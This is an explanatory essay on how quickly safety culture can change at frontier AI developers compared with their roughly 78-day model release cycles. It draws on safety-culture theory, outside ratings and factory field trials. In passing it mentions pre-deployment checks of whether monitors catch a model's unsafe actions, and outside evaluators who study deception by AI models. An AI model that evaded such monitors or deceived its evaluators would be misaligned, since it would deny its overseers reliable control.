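# How fast safety culture can change at frontier AI developers, compared with how often they release models

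## What safety culture is and how a change in it is measured

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that decide how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with its other goals. Nuclear engineers and regulators first used the phrase, which has since spread to airlines, hospitals and oil companies. More recently it has spread to frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These developers release a new leading model every few months. The usual view is that organisations need years to change how they treat danger. If both are true, a developer will go through several generations of models with habits it formed for an earlier one. Whether both are true depends a good deal on what has to change and how anyone could tell that it had.

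The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert committee that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary of the review meeting held after the Chernobyl accident that April. The group used the term again in 1988 in a set of basic safety principles, but did not define it until a third report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). That report defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and the people in them that give nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

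The word "overriding" matters because the group wanted plant operators to declare that safety comes, where necessary, before production and project schedules. Chernobyl had shown the danger of putting production first. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that delaying a planned safety test there by many hours kept power flowing to nearby factories with end-of-quarter quotas to meet, but left the late shift with a hazard it did not recognise.

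The IAEA group also expected everyone in the industry to respond to its description with "But this is what we do already". So it added an appendix of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself. It asked readers not to treat these as a yes/no checklist, because good procedures are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The group conceded that attitudes are intangible, but said they produce tangible signs that an assessor can use to test the attitudes behind them. Most attempts to measure safety culture rely on this assumption.

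### Schein's layers and Reason's components

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, described culture as three layers. The top layer is the visible practices, which he called artifacts. The middle layer is the values an organisation states in its policies and speeches. The bottom layer is the underlying assumptions, which members rarely discuss because they take them for granted. nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes his advice for identifying these assumptions, which is to look for places where the practices contradict the stated values and then work out what is driving the practices.

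xAI offers a good place to try this. Like most of its competitors it has a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and in that framework it committed itself to sharing evaluation results. It nonetheless released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish such results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. The framework is the stated value and the missing card is the practice. The assumption underneath is a guess: perhaps that paperwork can wait and a launch can't, perhaps only that nobody would mind.

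James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, divided safety culture differently in a 1997 book on organisational accidents. He asked what people must do for an organisation to know its own dangers. His ideal was an "informed" culture, supported by four other kinds of culture.

In a reporting culture, people report errors and near misses, including their own. Anthropic promised something like this in version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff would be able to report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive.

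People will only use a reporting channel in a just culture, which does not punish honest mistakes but can still punish recklessness or wilful misconduct. Meta is a cautionary example. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly grading of leading developers, called the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but faulted the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

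In a flexible culture, authority passes during an emergency to whoever knows most about the problem. NVIDIA's framework describes regular safety drills and risk teams with the authority and expertise to intervene. OpenAI leaves more authority with its leaders. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the leaders can decide without it.

An organisation with a learning culture draws conclusions from what people report and makes changes based on them. Meta has committed to designing new tests when its threat modelling with outside experts identifies a new way a model could cause catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues rate this provision the best of its kind, but they add that the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, so it may miss less serious warnings.

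All of these examples except the complaint about Meta's non-disparagement agreement are promises or provisions in documents. In Schein's terms, they are evidence about the middle layer.

### Four things that change at different speeds

People often describe cultural change as fast or slow without distinguishing between written rules, behaviour, safety climate and safety norms. For example, a developer might decide not to release any model until the evaluation team has signed off its results.

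A written rule exists from the day the company publishes it, and the company can remove it just as quickly. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams (outsiders who attack a model to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In the August version, it stated only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3 after nine months and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

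Behaviour is whether releases actually wait for the signature. It can lag behind the rule or improve without one. A manager who checks every release can probably change behaviour within weeks, but only while the checks continue.

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about what their managers reward and expect on safety. It is the measurable part of safety culture, and researchers have changed it in workplace trials. Safety climate can differ from behaviour. For example, staff may see every release wait for the required sign-off and still believe that shipping on time is how to get promoted.

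A safety norm is a practice that people in an organisation follow, and expect each other to follow, without anyone making them. If sign-off had become a norm, an engineer who suggested skipping it would get puzzled looks from colleagues before any manager heard of it.

Norms can also change while the rule stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how repeated departures from a rule come to seem normal when each causes no visible harm. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. They were free to object, but their objections did not determine the decision.

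A company can have a good rule, good behaviour under supervision and good survey answers and still lack the norm. The most useful test is whether people follow the practice when doing so has a downside, such as a delayed launch or a lost customer, and nobody outside the company is watching. A practice that holds under both conditions is probably a norm. If following it has no downside, an observer learns very little from seeing people do it, and if a regulator is in the room, they may be doing it for the regulator.

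Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, is a clear example of failing this test. Kroll and colleagues describe how its risk department ran a stress test and found that the bank's bond portfolio was vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The safety practice had worked up to that point. Acting on the result would have meant giving up short-term profit, and the department instead changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that caused its collapse. An auditor checking only whether required practices had been carried out could still have marked the stress test as done.

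Permission to raise a concern isn't enough by itself, so the same paper suggests looking in advance at whether the organisation has already agreed to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time, and whether it has accepted the short-term loss this brings.

A test that depends on nobody watching is hard to apply, because the evidence mostly turns up afterwards, in records a company releases after an incident, former employees' accounts, or an investigator's findings. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff) would see more, and sooner, but their presence changes the conditions of the test. Evidence from outside assessors may become more common. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until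 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Good conduct in front of those auditors will be weaker evidence of a norm than the same conduct before they arrived.

### Can anyone install a safety culture?

Some sociologists think the whole way people talk about safety culture is mistaken. References to safety culture in popular and academic writing more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey 2009) identifies three ideas of culture in that literature. Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes people to act safely, and some treat it as a feature of organisations that managers can engineer. Others, including Susan Silbey of MIT, hold that culture both emerges from what people do and shapes it, so nobody can separate it from what people do and use it as a tool for preventing accidents.

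Her objection is partly political. Researchers who think of culture as attitude tend to measure the attitudes of individuals, often those with the least authority, who are then held responsible for accidents. This approach leaves out conflicts of interest inside the organisation and who has the power to settle them. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2016), writing from within safety research, worry that narrowing "culture" to the part that concerns safety could lose the rigour that made the concept worth borrowing from anthropology.

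Kroll and colleagues (one of whom works at Google Research) apply the argument to AI. They repeat Silbey's observation that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system that somebody could install. The elements of a safety culture do not have predictable effects on risk, and Kroll and colleagues' best example is the in-house critic. Many organisations appoint someone to argue the pessimistic case. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic or the rest of the team saw it as a procedural exercise. A critic without independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions may provide only the appearance of scrutiny.

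Silbey's objection to the idea that a safety culture can be installed seems right. It is less of a problem for measurement, as long as one is careful about what is being measured. If Silbey is correct, there is no date on which a culture "has changed". Suppose a developer launches a safety programme in March and staff give better answers to a questionnaire in September. This doesn't show that the programme caused the improvement, or that anything deeper than the answers has changed. An observer can date only narrower things: a new rule, a new behaviour, a change in survey answers, or an episode in which staff kept to a practice or dropped it. Any claim about how fast culture changes has to be about one of these.

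The result also depends on whose norms are measured. Silbey wants researchers to study disagreement inside organisations, and she thinks competing centres of power can make a technology safer. An AI developer's research, product and security teams may well have different norms, and a company-wide average could hide the one group whose norms determine whether a model is released. Measuring how often the safety team prevails in disagreements with the product team would probably be more informative than asking all employees how much they care about safety.

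### Surveys, incident reports and interviews

The standard tool for measuring safety culture is the climate survey, an employee questionnaire about what managers pay attention to, whether employees feel able to report problems, and what happens when safety conflicts with the schedule. Repeating the survey produces a series of dated scores, which makes it the most convenient way to study how fast culture changes. But employees may give the answers they think management wants, and few people who publish these questionnaires have checked them against accident records.

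A survey can also resemble a climate survey without being one. In its framework, xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, not about safety climate. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire has 35 questions, sixteen of them on whistleblowing policies, but the company answers it rather than its staff.

Incident and near-miss reports arrive continuously, so in principle they could show a change within weeks. But a rise in reports may mean either more danger or more honest reporting, and one would hope to see a rise in a company that has just begun to protect people who report. A low count is also hard to interpret. Kroll and colleagues list routing findings through legal and public-relations departments as a symptom of a "no bad news" culture in AI companies, and in such a company many reports will be stopped before anyone counts them. The usual remedy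 is to compare the reports with an independent record of events, such as system logs.

Of these tools, only interviews get near Schein's bottom layer, because an interviewer can ask why practice differs from policy. Interviews are slow, depend on the interviewer's skill, and require people who are free to talk. NVIDIA says it interviews its engineering teams to pick up early warning signs of risk. Former employees are the natural people for outsiders to ask, but a non-disparagement agreement of the kind Meta has enforced can keep them quiet.

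### Outside ratings of AI developers

Since outsiders seldom see the results of any of these, most public comparison of developers relies on ratings, and most ratings rely on documents.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 10% means it shows awareness but gives almost no detail, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve frameworks on every criterion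 would score 54%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

On the criterion for risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA did best, with 75%, for its drills, its interviews and a promise to build risk awareness into engineers' daily work. Anthropic received 50% for mandatory periodic training in information security, and xAI 50% for the employee survey it may carry out. The figure covers this one criterion. There are separate scores for leadership's stated commitment and for "speak-up" culture, and on the latter Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 reached 90%. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, a fact the authors disclose.)

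These criteria belong to a larger group, risk governance, whose results bear more directly on speed. The median score for risk governance was 20% and the best-of-everyone score was 75%, the widest gap in any part of the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the practices already exist in fields such as banking and nuclear power, and that AI companies just haven't adopted them. If so, a developer could improve its governance on paper quite fast, because it would have little to invent.

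The Future of Life Institute's assessment is broader. For its July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public sources and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. It grouped this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. One indicator, whether employees feel they can safely report concerns, comes close to measuring safety climate. Reviewers judge it from leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents.

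Five developers appear in both ratings. The percentages below are from Stelling and colleagues, and the grades from the Future of Life Institute.

| Developer | Framework, overall | Framework, risk governance | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C | C |
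| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F | F |

Of the other four companies in the July edition, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. That is a fair description of the written rules, but it doesn't show whether anyone at those companies now behaves differently, since perhaps no developer ever came close to acting on such a pledge.

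Ratings of published documents are limited because a company may do more or less than it writes down, and both sets of raters acknowledge this. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, which doesn't show whether the process is good. For example, a framework can include a threshold that is too high to catch anything. They also worry that public scoring may tempt companies to make strong commitments for the sake of their reputation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on what it can document may undervalue safety culture in particular.

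xAI shows how far this can go. Its framework earned 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up provisions. The index's reviewers, with later and broader evidence, gave it an F for governance and found no sign of a meaningful safety team. Nor does agreement between the two ratings count for as much as it might, because the index takes its framework indicators, and some of the evidence under them, from SaferAI.

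Ratings are even weaker as a measure of speed. The December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index covered eight companies (Fortune, 2025). The July 2026 edition had two new indicators and a new reviewer, and for the first time xAI did not return the questionnaire. These changes may explain some of the difference in overall grades between the two editions. The same problem affects the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, which scores only what companies disclose. Its average fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but the 2025 edition added indicators and companies it had never scored before. The last two editions of the AI Safety Index were also seven months apart, so even with unchanged methods it could not date a change in a developer's conduct to within a release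 cycle.

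## How long a release cycle is and how it compares with the pace of organisational change

A release cycle is the time between a developer's public release of one leading model and the release of its next one. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with four other leading models in between (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). Those five cycles took 392 days, an average of about 78 days each. The next leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Including that cycle leaves the average at about 78 days.

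| Developer | First release counted | Latest release counted | Leading releases in between | Days | Average interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | 467 | 78 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) | 153 | 77 days |
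| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 (limited access) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November 2026 | None | 41 | 41 days |

For Anthropic and Google, the table starts with their current top series, so Anthropic's average is based on two intervals and Google's figure on one. Google's figure would be even shorter if counted from Argon's release to the wider public, which Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates to a couple of weeks before Carbon.

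The averages also depend on what counts as a leading release. The OpenAI figure leaves out GPT-5.1 (an update to GPT-5), GPT-5.3-Codex (a coding model) and GPT-6.2 Sol (a cheaper model released the same day as GPT-6.2 Astra). Including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex lowers the average to 58 days. Counting only whole-number generations gives a single cycle of 392 days, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.

Anthropic releases each of its top models under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users. The table counts each pair once because both names refer to the same model. It leaves out other releases, including the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) and Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September). Counting those two would halve Anthropic's average time between releases to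 38 days.

Journalists face the same problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* calls the two models Anthropic's first frontier models since the company called for a slowdown in AI development. That is true only if Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released ten days after the essay calling for the slowdown, doesn't count. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon eight days after Carbon. The table omits Neon because Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) still calls Carbon the company's most powerful model.

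For safety culture, the relevant release cycle is the time between staff decisions on whether to release a model more capable than any the company has released before. Updates numbered after the decimal point often require such a decision, but cheaper variants seldom do. So 78 days seems a better guide than 38 or 392, though this way of counting is a convention and a different one would change the comparisons below.

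### Release intervals and development time

A developer works on several models at once, and each takes longer to build than the gap between releases. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), implies that a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took roughly 20 weeks in 2024, which is nearly two of today's release cycles. One of the framework's danger signs is an AI system that lets OpenAI make such an improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks.

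GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, is a weaker clue. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), gives it as 18 May 2026. If correct, that is six months before the model's release and more than three months before GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI may have built both models on the same base, but either way, some of the work behind GPT-6.2 Astra probably began before GPT-6 Astra's release.

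A developer can delay training one model while still releasing another, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the start moved from November to January. Fable 5.2 was still released on 9 November.

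Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks is a little over half of a 78-day cycle, which supports his description. However, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post hostile to Anthropic, makes this objection but accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

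OpenAI's release dates are no better a guide to its caution. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Both happened between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, yet that interval was three days shorter than average. A developer with several models in progress can slow one down without leaving a visible gap in its releases.

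The overlap also affects how soon a change in safety practice becomes visible. A new rule about public release can apply to the next model, but a new rule about pretraining will first apply to a model whose pretraining starts after the rule is adopted, and the public may not see that model for several more cycles. Meanwhile the developer will keep releasing models trained under its old practices, so those releases won't reflect its current training culture.

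### Where safety decisions fall in a cycle

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by employees) and external deployment (release to outside users). A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, the developer has to decide how to contain the model and whether to start or continue a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Reinforcement learning is a later part of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to research.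 In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. This would reverse the current default, in which a run continues unless somebody makes the case for stopping it.

The review before internal use matters even though no customer has the model yet, because employees can give the model access to the internet and to company systems, where it can do damage. They can also use it to build its successor. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether its monitors can detect unsafe actions.

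For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this wait as an experiment. Tech Trenches objects that safety and security work are exempt and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei also wants American law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. That is about as long as one of OpenAI's release cycles, but the developer could still sell the model during the wait and would only be restricted in using it to build the next one.

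Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests, examines alerts from internal use and has outside parties test its most capable models. Google gave a limited group of cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, used their feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards, and released it more widely 13 days later.

Which stage of a release cycle matters most can depend on how dangerous the developer thinks the model is. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. As long as OpenAI's models stayed below Critical, the company could treat public release as the main decision. In August 2026 it had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical in cybersecurity, so the question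 of safeguards came up during training.

Other developers' frameworks also spread safety work over several stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Outsiders can see far more of the decision to release a model than of earlier decisions, because a release has a date and a model they can try. A decision to continue a training run is usually not public unless the company announces it. Much of what a safety norm would have to govern is therefore hard for outsiders to observe.

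### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months. People familiar with the work told the newspaper that testers had six months with GPT-4. One tester said it took two months of testing to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

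In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 outside testers before launching GPT-4o in 2024, and that they had access to successive versions of the model "for several months before deployment".

Within days of the newspaper's report, OpenAI published the version of its framework that defends a different approach. It said that because it could now deploy better models more often, it needed "scalable" evaluations that keep up with faster releases, and periodic deeper studies to check that these evaluations were sound. This is reasonable for dangers that somebody has already thought to test for, but it works less well for the kind of discovery that the GPT-4 tester described. Even if testers got the next model on the day its predecessor came out, two months of exploration would leave less than three weeks of a 78-day cycle to fix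 whatever they found.

Since then, developers have disclosed more about the conditions for release than about how many days testers have. OpenAI says that its stronger evidence requirements slow releases, and that it has held models back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and lost a good part of its lead as a result. Google's figure of 13 days with Carbon is precise, but it covers only the limited preview and leaves out any earlier testing. These disclosures do not show whether testers now get more time than they did in April 2025. A longer delay does not necessarily mean more testing, since a company may spend the time building safeguards.

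Some work by outside evaluators now takes longer than a release cycle. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI signed the agreement on 16 November 2026. If the company keeps to its average release interval, its next leading model is due in early February, before Apollo has finished.

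The courts now have before them the question of whether the pace of releases is itself a cultural fault. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts "rapid model development over safety and accountability".

### Organisational change on the same calendar

OpenAI's scheduled reviews of its own rules are less frequent than its model releases. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company assesses that framework at least once a year and considers at least every six months whether to update the safety and security reports for its most capable models. With a release every 78 days, four or five leading models can come out between annual assessments, and two between six-monthly reviews. These are minimum frequencies, and a model whose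 capabilities change after further training needs a revised report regardless of the schedule.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks the usual pace of risk management is too slow for AI. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he warns that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He proposes that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by publishing an early version, noticing what is wrong with it, and revising it. He would prefer critics to focus on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open, rather than on the lack of rigour in each version.

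Karnofsky's approach would probably speed up changes to written rules, but its effect on norms is less clear. People come to expect a practice of each other by repeating it, and they have little time to do so if the rule changes every few months. Frequent revision can also hide a retreat, because a weaker rule looks like another routine revision. The approach seems most promising where the details of a test keep changing but the obligation to act on its result stays fixed.

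The following calculation is illustrative and does not measure any real developer. Suppose there is a gap between how an organisation treats danger and how it should, and the organisation closes that gap at a steady proportional rate. After t days it has closed a share of 1 − e^(−t/τ), where the time constant τ is the number of days it takes to close about 63% of the gap. Over one 78-day release cycle, it closes a share of 1 − e^(−78/τ).

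| Time constant τ | Share of the gap closed in one cycle | Cycles needed to close 90% | Lasting gap if each release adds one unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 58% | 2.7 | 1.7 units |
| One year | 19% | 10.8 | 5.2 units |
| Three years | 7% | 32.3 | 14.5 units |

The last column allows for the required precautions to change. A more capable model usually needs precautions that its predecessor did not, so the column assumes that each release widens the gap by one unit. The gap then settles at the level where the organisation closes one unit per cycle, which is one divided by the share in the second column. An organisation with a time constant of three years would keep improving but would be 14.5 releases' worth of precautions behind after each release.

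Real organisations don't change this smoothly. An accident can close much of a gap in a week, and a change of leadership can reopen it. The time constant is also likely to be much shorter for supervised behaviour than for a norm. How much of a gap closes in one cycle also depends on which releases define the cycle. Over the 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6, an organisation with a time constant of one year would close 66% of a fixed gap.

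The second calculation, also an illustration, is about how soon an observer could recognise a change. If a developer follows its own safety rules in 60% of its releases, and each release is independent, the chance of five clean releases in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Five releases take OpenAI about 13 months, so at that pace an observer could see a clean record for more than a year even if the developer had not changed at all.

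A developer that follows its rules only 60% of the time is unlikely to produce five clean releases in a row. But five clean releases are much weaker evidence that a developer has reformed rather than being mediocre, because one that follows its rules 80% of the time has a 33% chance of producing them. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 14 clean releases, or about three years at 78 days each. These figures also assume that releases are independent, which real releases are not. If the same regulator or journalists were watching all five, the developer may have behaved well each time for the same reason, and the record would be weaker evidence than the figures suggest.

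An observer could learn faster by counting safety reviews instead of releases. With one review at each of OpenAI's three stages, five releases would give 15 reviews. If the reviews were independent, a developer that followed its rules in 60% of them would have less than a one in a thousand chance of following them in all 15. Reviews of the same model are hardly independent, so the true gain would be smaller. The observer would also need access to the reviews done before training and internal use, which only the company's own staff and the outsiders it lets in can currently see.

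## How quickly managers can change safety behaviour

Psychologists have found, mostly in factory studies, that supervised behaviour can change in a few months. Many of these studies come from Dov Zohar of the Technion in Haifa, who studied why workers so often skip precautions that protect them.

### How employees work out the real priority

Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so employees learn little from hearing it. They learn more when safety and the schedule conflict. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, describe workers as gathering evidence from these conflicts. Workers notice what their supervisors ask about, praise and let pass when the team is behind. If supervisors usually put speed first, workers conclude that the company rewards speed, and they work accordingly.

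If a supervisor spends a conversation on output and ends it with a reminder to work safely, workers will take the conversation to be about output, even if he repeats the reminder every day. Zohar and Polachek wanted supervisors to discuss safety and output together, for example by naming the safety rule that matters most for the current job. At an AI developer, a team lead might do the equivalent by asking which evaluation results are missing and moving the launch date if they are late.

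Zohar and Luria (2003) explain in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* that a precaution takes time and effort now, while the accident it prevents would probably not have happened that day anyway. A supervisor's approval or annoyance is also immediate, so it can outweigh that time and effort.

If a supervisor starts asking different questions, workers may at first comply only because someone is checking. Once they have seen the supervisor hold to the new priority on days when it reduces output, they come to expect it and know that their colleagues do too. Much later, if at all, the practice becomes an assumption that nobody thinks to discuss. *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA* (2004), by BST, a consultancy that NASA hired, states the general rule as "Climate changes faster than culture."

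The order of the first two steps is less certain. In Zohar's theory, workers' perceptions of what gets rewarded change first and then alter their behaviour. In his trials, he measured perceptions only before and after, so the results can't show whether perceptions or behaviour changed first. He did not measure assumptions.

Workers learn how much safety matters mostly from their immediate boss. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, found that a company's overall climate affected workers' behaviour entirely through the climate of their own group. Groups in the same company differed because supervisors had discretion over how to apply formal procedures. According to *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, how consistently a supervisor acted across situations also predicted how far the group's members agreed about its climate.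 So if an AI developer's chief executive publishes an essay on caution, engineers will probably judge it by what their team leads do the following week.

### The field experiments

Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, gave line supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. The figures came from interviews with workers about recent conversations. The supervisors' own managers saw the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of conversations that dealt with safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%, minor injuries fell, and earplug use and safety-climate scores improved. The 18 control groups did not change.

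Zohar and Luria tried a similar method in an oil refinery and two food plants, this time involving senior management. They spent two months recording normal behaviour. For the next three months, supervisors received feedback every two weeks, and their managers told them how they compared with other supervisors and set goals for the next two weeks. Observers counted unsafe acts from a short list drawn up by each plant's safety officers and line managers, and kept counting for four months after the feedback ended.

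| Site | Conversations about safety, before | Conversations about safety, end of follow-up | Unsafe acts, before | Unsafe acts, afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% | 70% | 20% | Near zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | 30% | Near zero, except that housekeeping took longer |
| Baked-goods plant | 54% | 68% | 16% | Near zero |
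| Dairy plant | 15% | Nearly 50% | Not stated | Nearly 30% |

Most of the unsafe acts in the refinery had almost disappeared by the end of the three months, which is slightly longer than OpenAI's average release cycle of 78 days. Earlier attempts there that targeted workers directly had produced no lasting change. Conversations about safety also became more frequent after the feedback stopped, which Zohar and Luria take as a sign that managers had redefined the supervisor's job.

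Zohar and Luria considered four months long enough for the new practice to become a norm. That seems generous, since observers were still visiting the plants and supervisors were still accountable to their managers for how safely people worked. The results are good evidence that behaviour changed under supervision, but much weaker evidence that a norm formed. They also report no control groups in the manuscript, and they measured safety climate only at the refinery, where it had improved two months after the feedback ended.

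The dairy plant is the most instructive of the three for AI developers. Workers there were supposed to keep doors shut to separate noisy areas from traffic. A forklift driver had to stop, open the door, drive through, stop again and close it, many times a day, so drivers jammed the doors open. This habit improved least, and Zohar and Luria blame the extra effort that closing the doors required. AI developers face a far greater burden when safety requires them to delay a finished model.

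At the manager's request, the dairy plant's supervisors also received feedback on product quality. Conversations about safety and quality both became more frequent, but those about quality remained more common throughout. A company can pay more attention to safety without ranking it higher among its priorities.

The 2014 trial was the most rigorous, because Zohar and Polachek randomly assigned supervisors. It covered 364 workers in 26 teams at a heavy-manufacturing company. Thirteen supervisors received two feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart, and the other thirteen received none. Students phoned workers at random times to ask what had seemed important to their supervisor in their last conversation, and each supervisor in the feedback group saw his team's answers as a bar chart. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training and did not advise supervisors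 on which goals to set.

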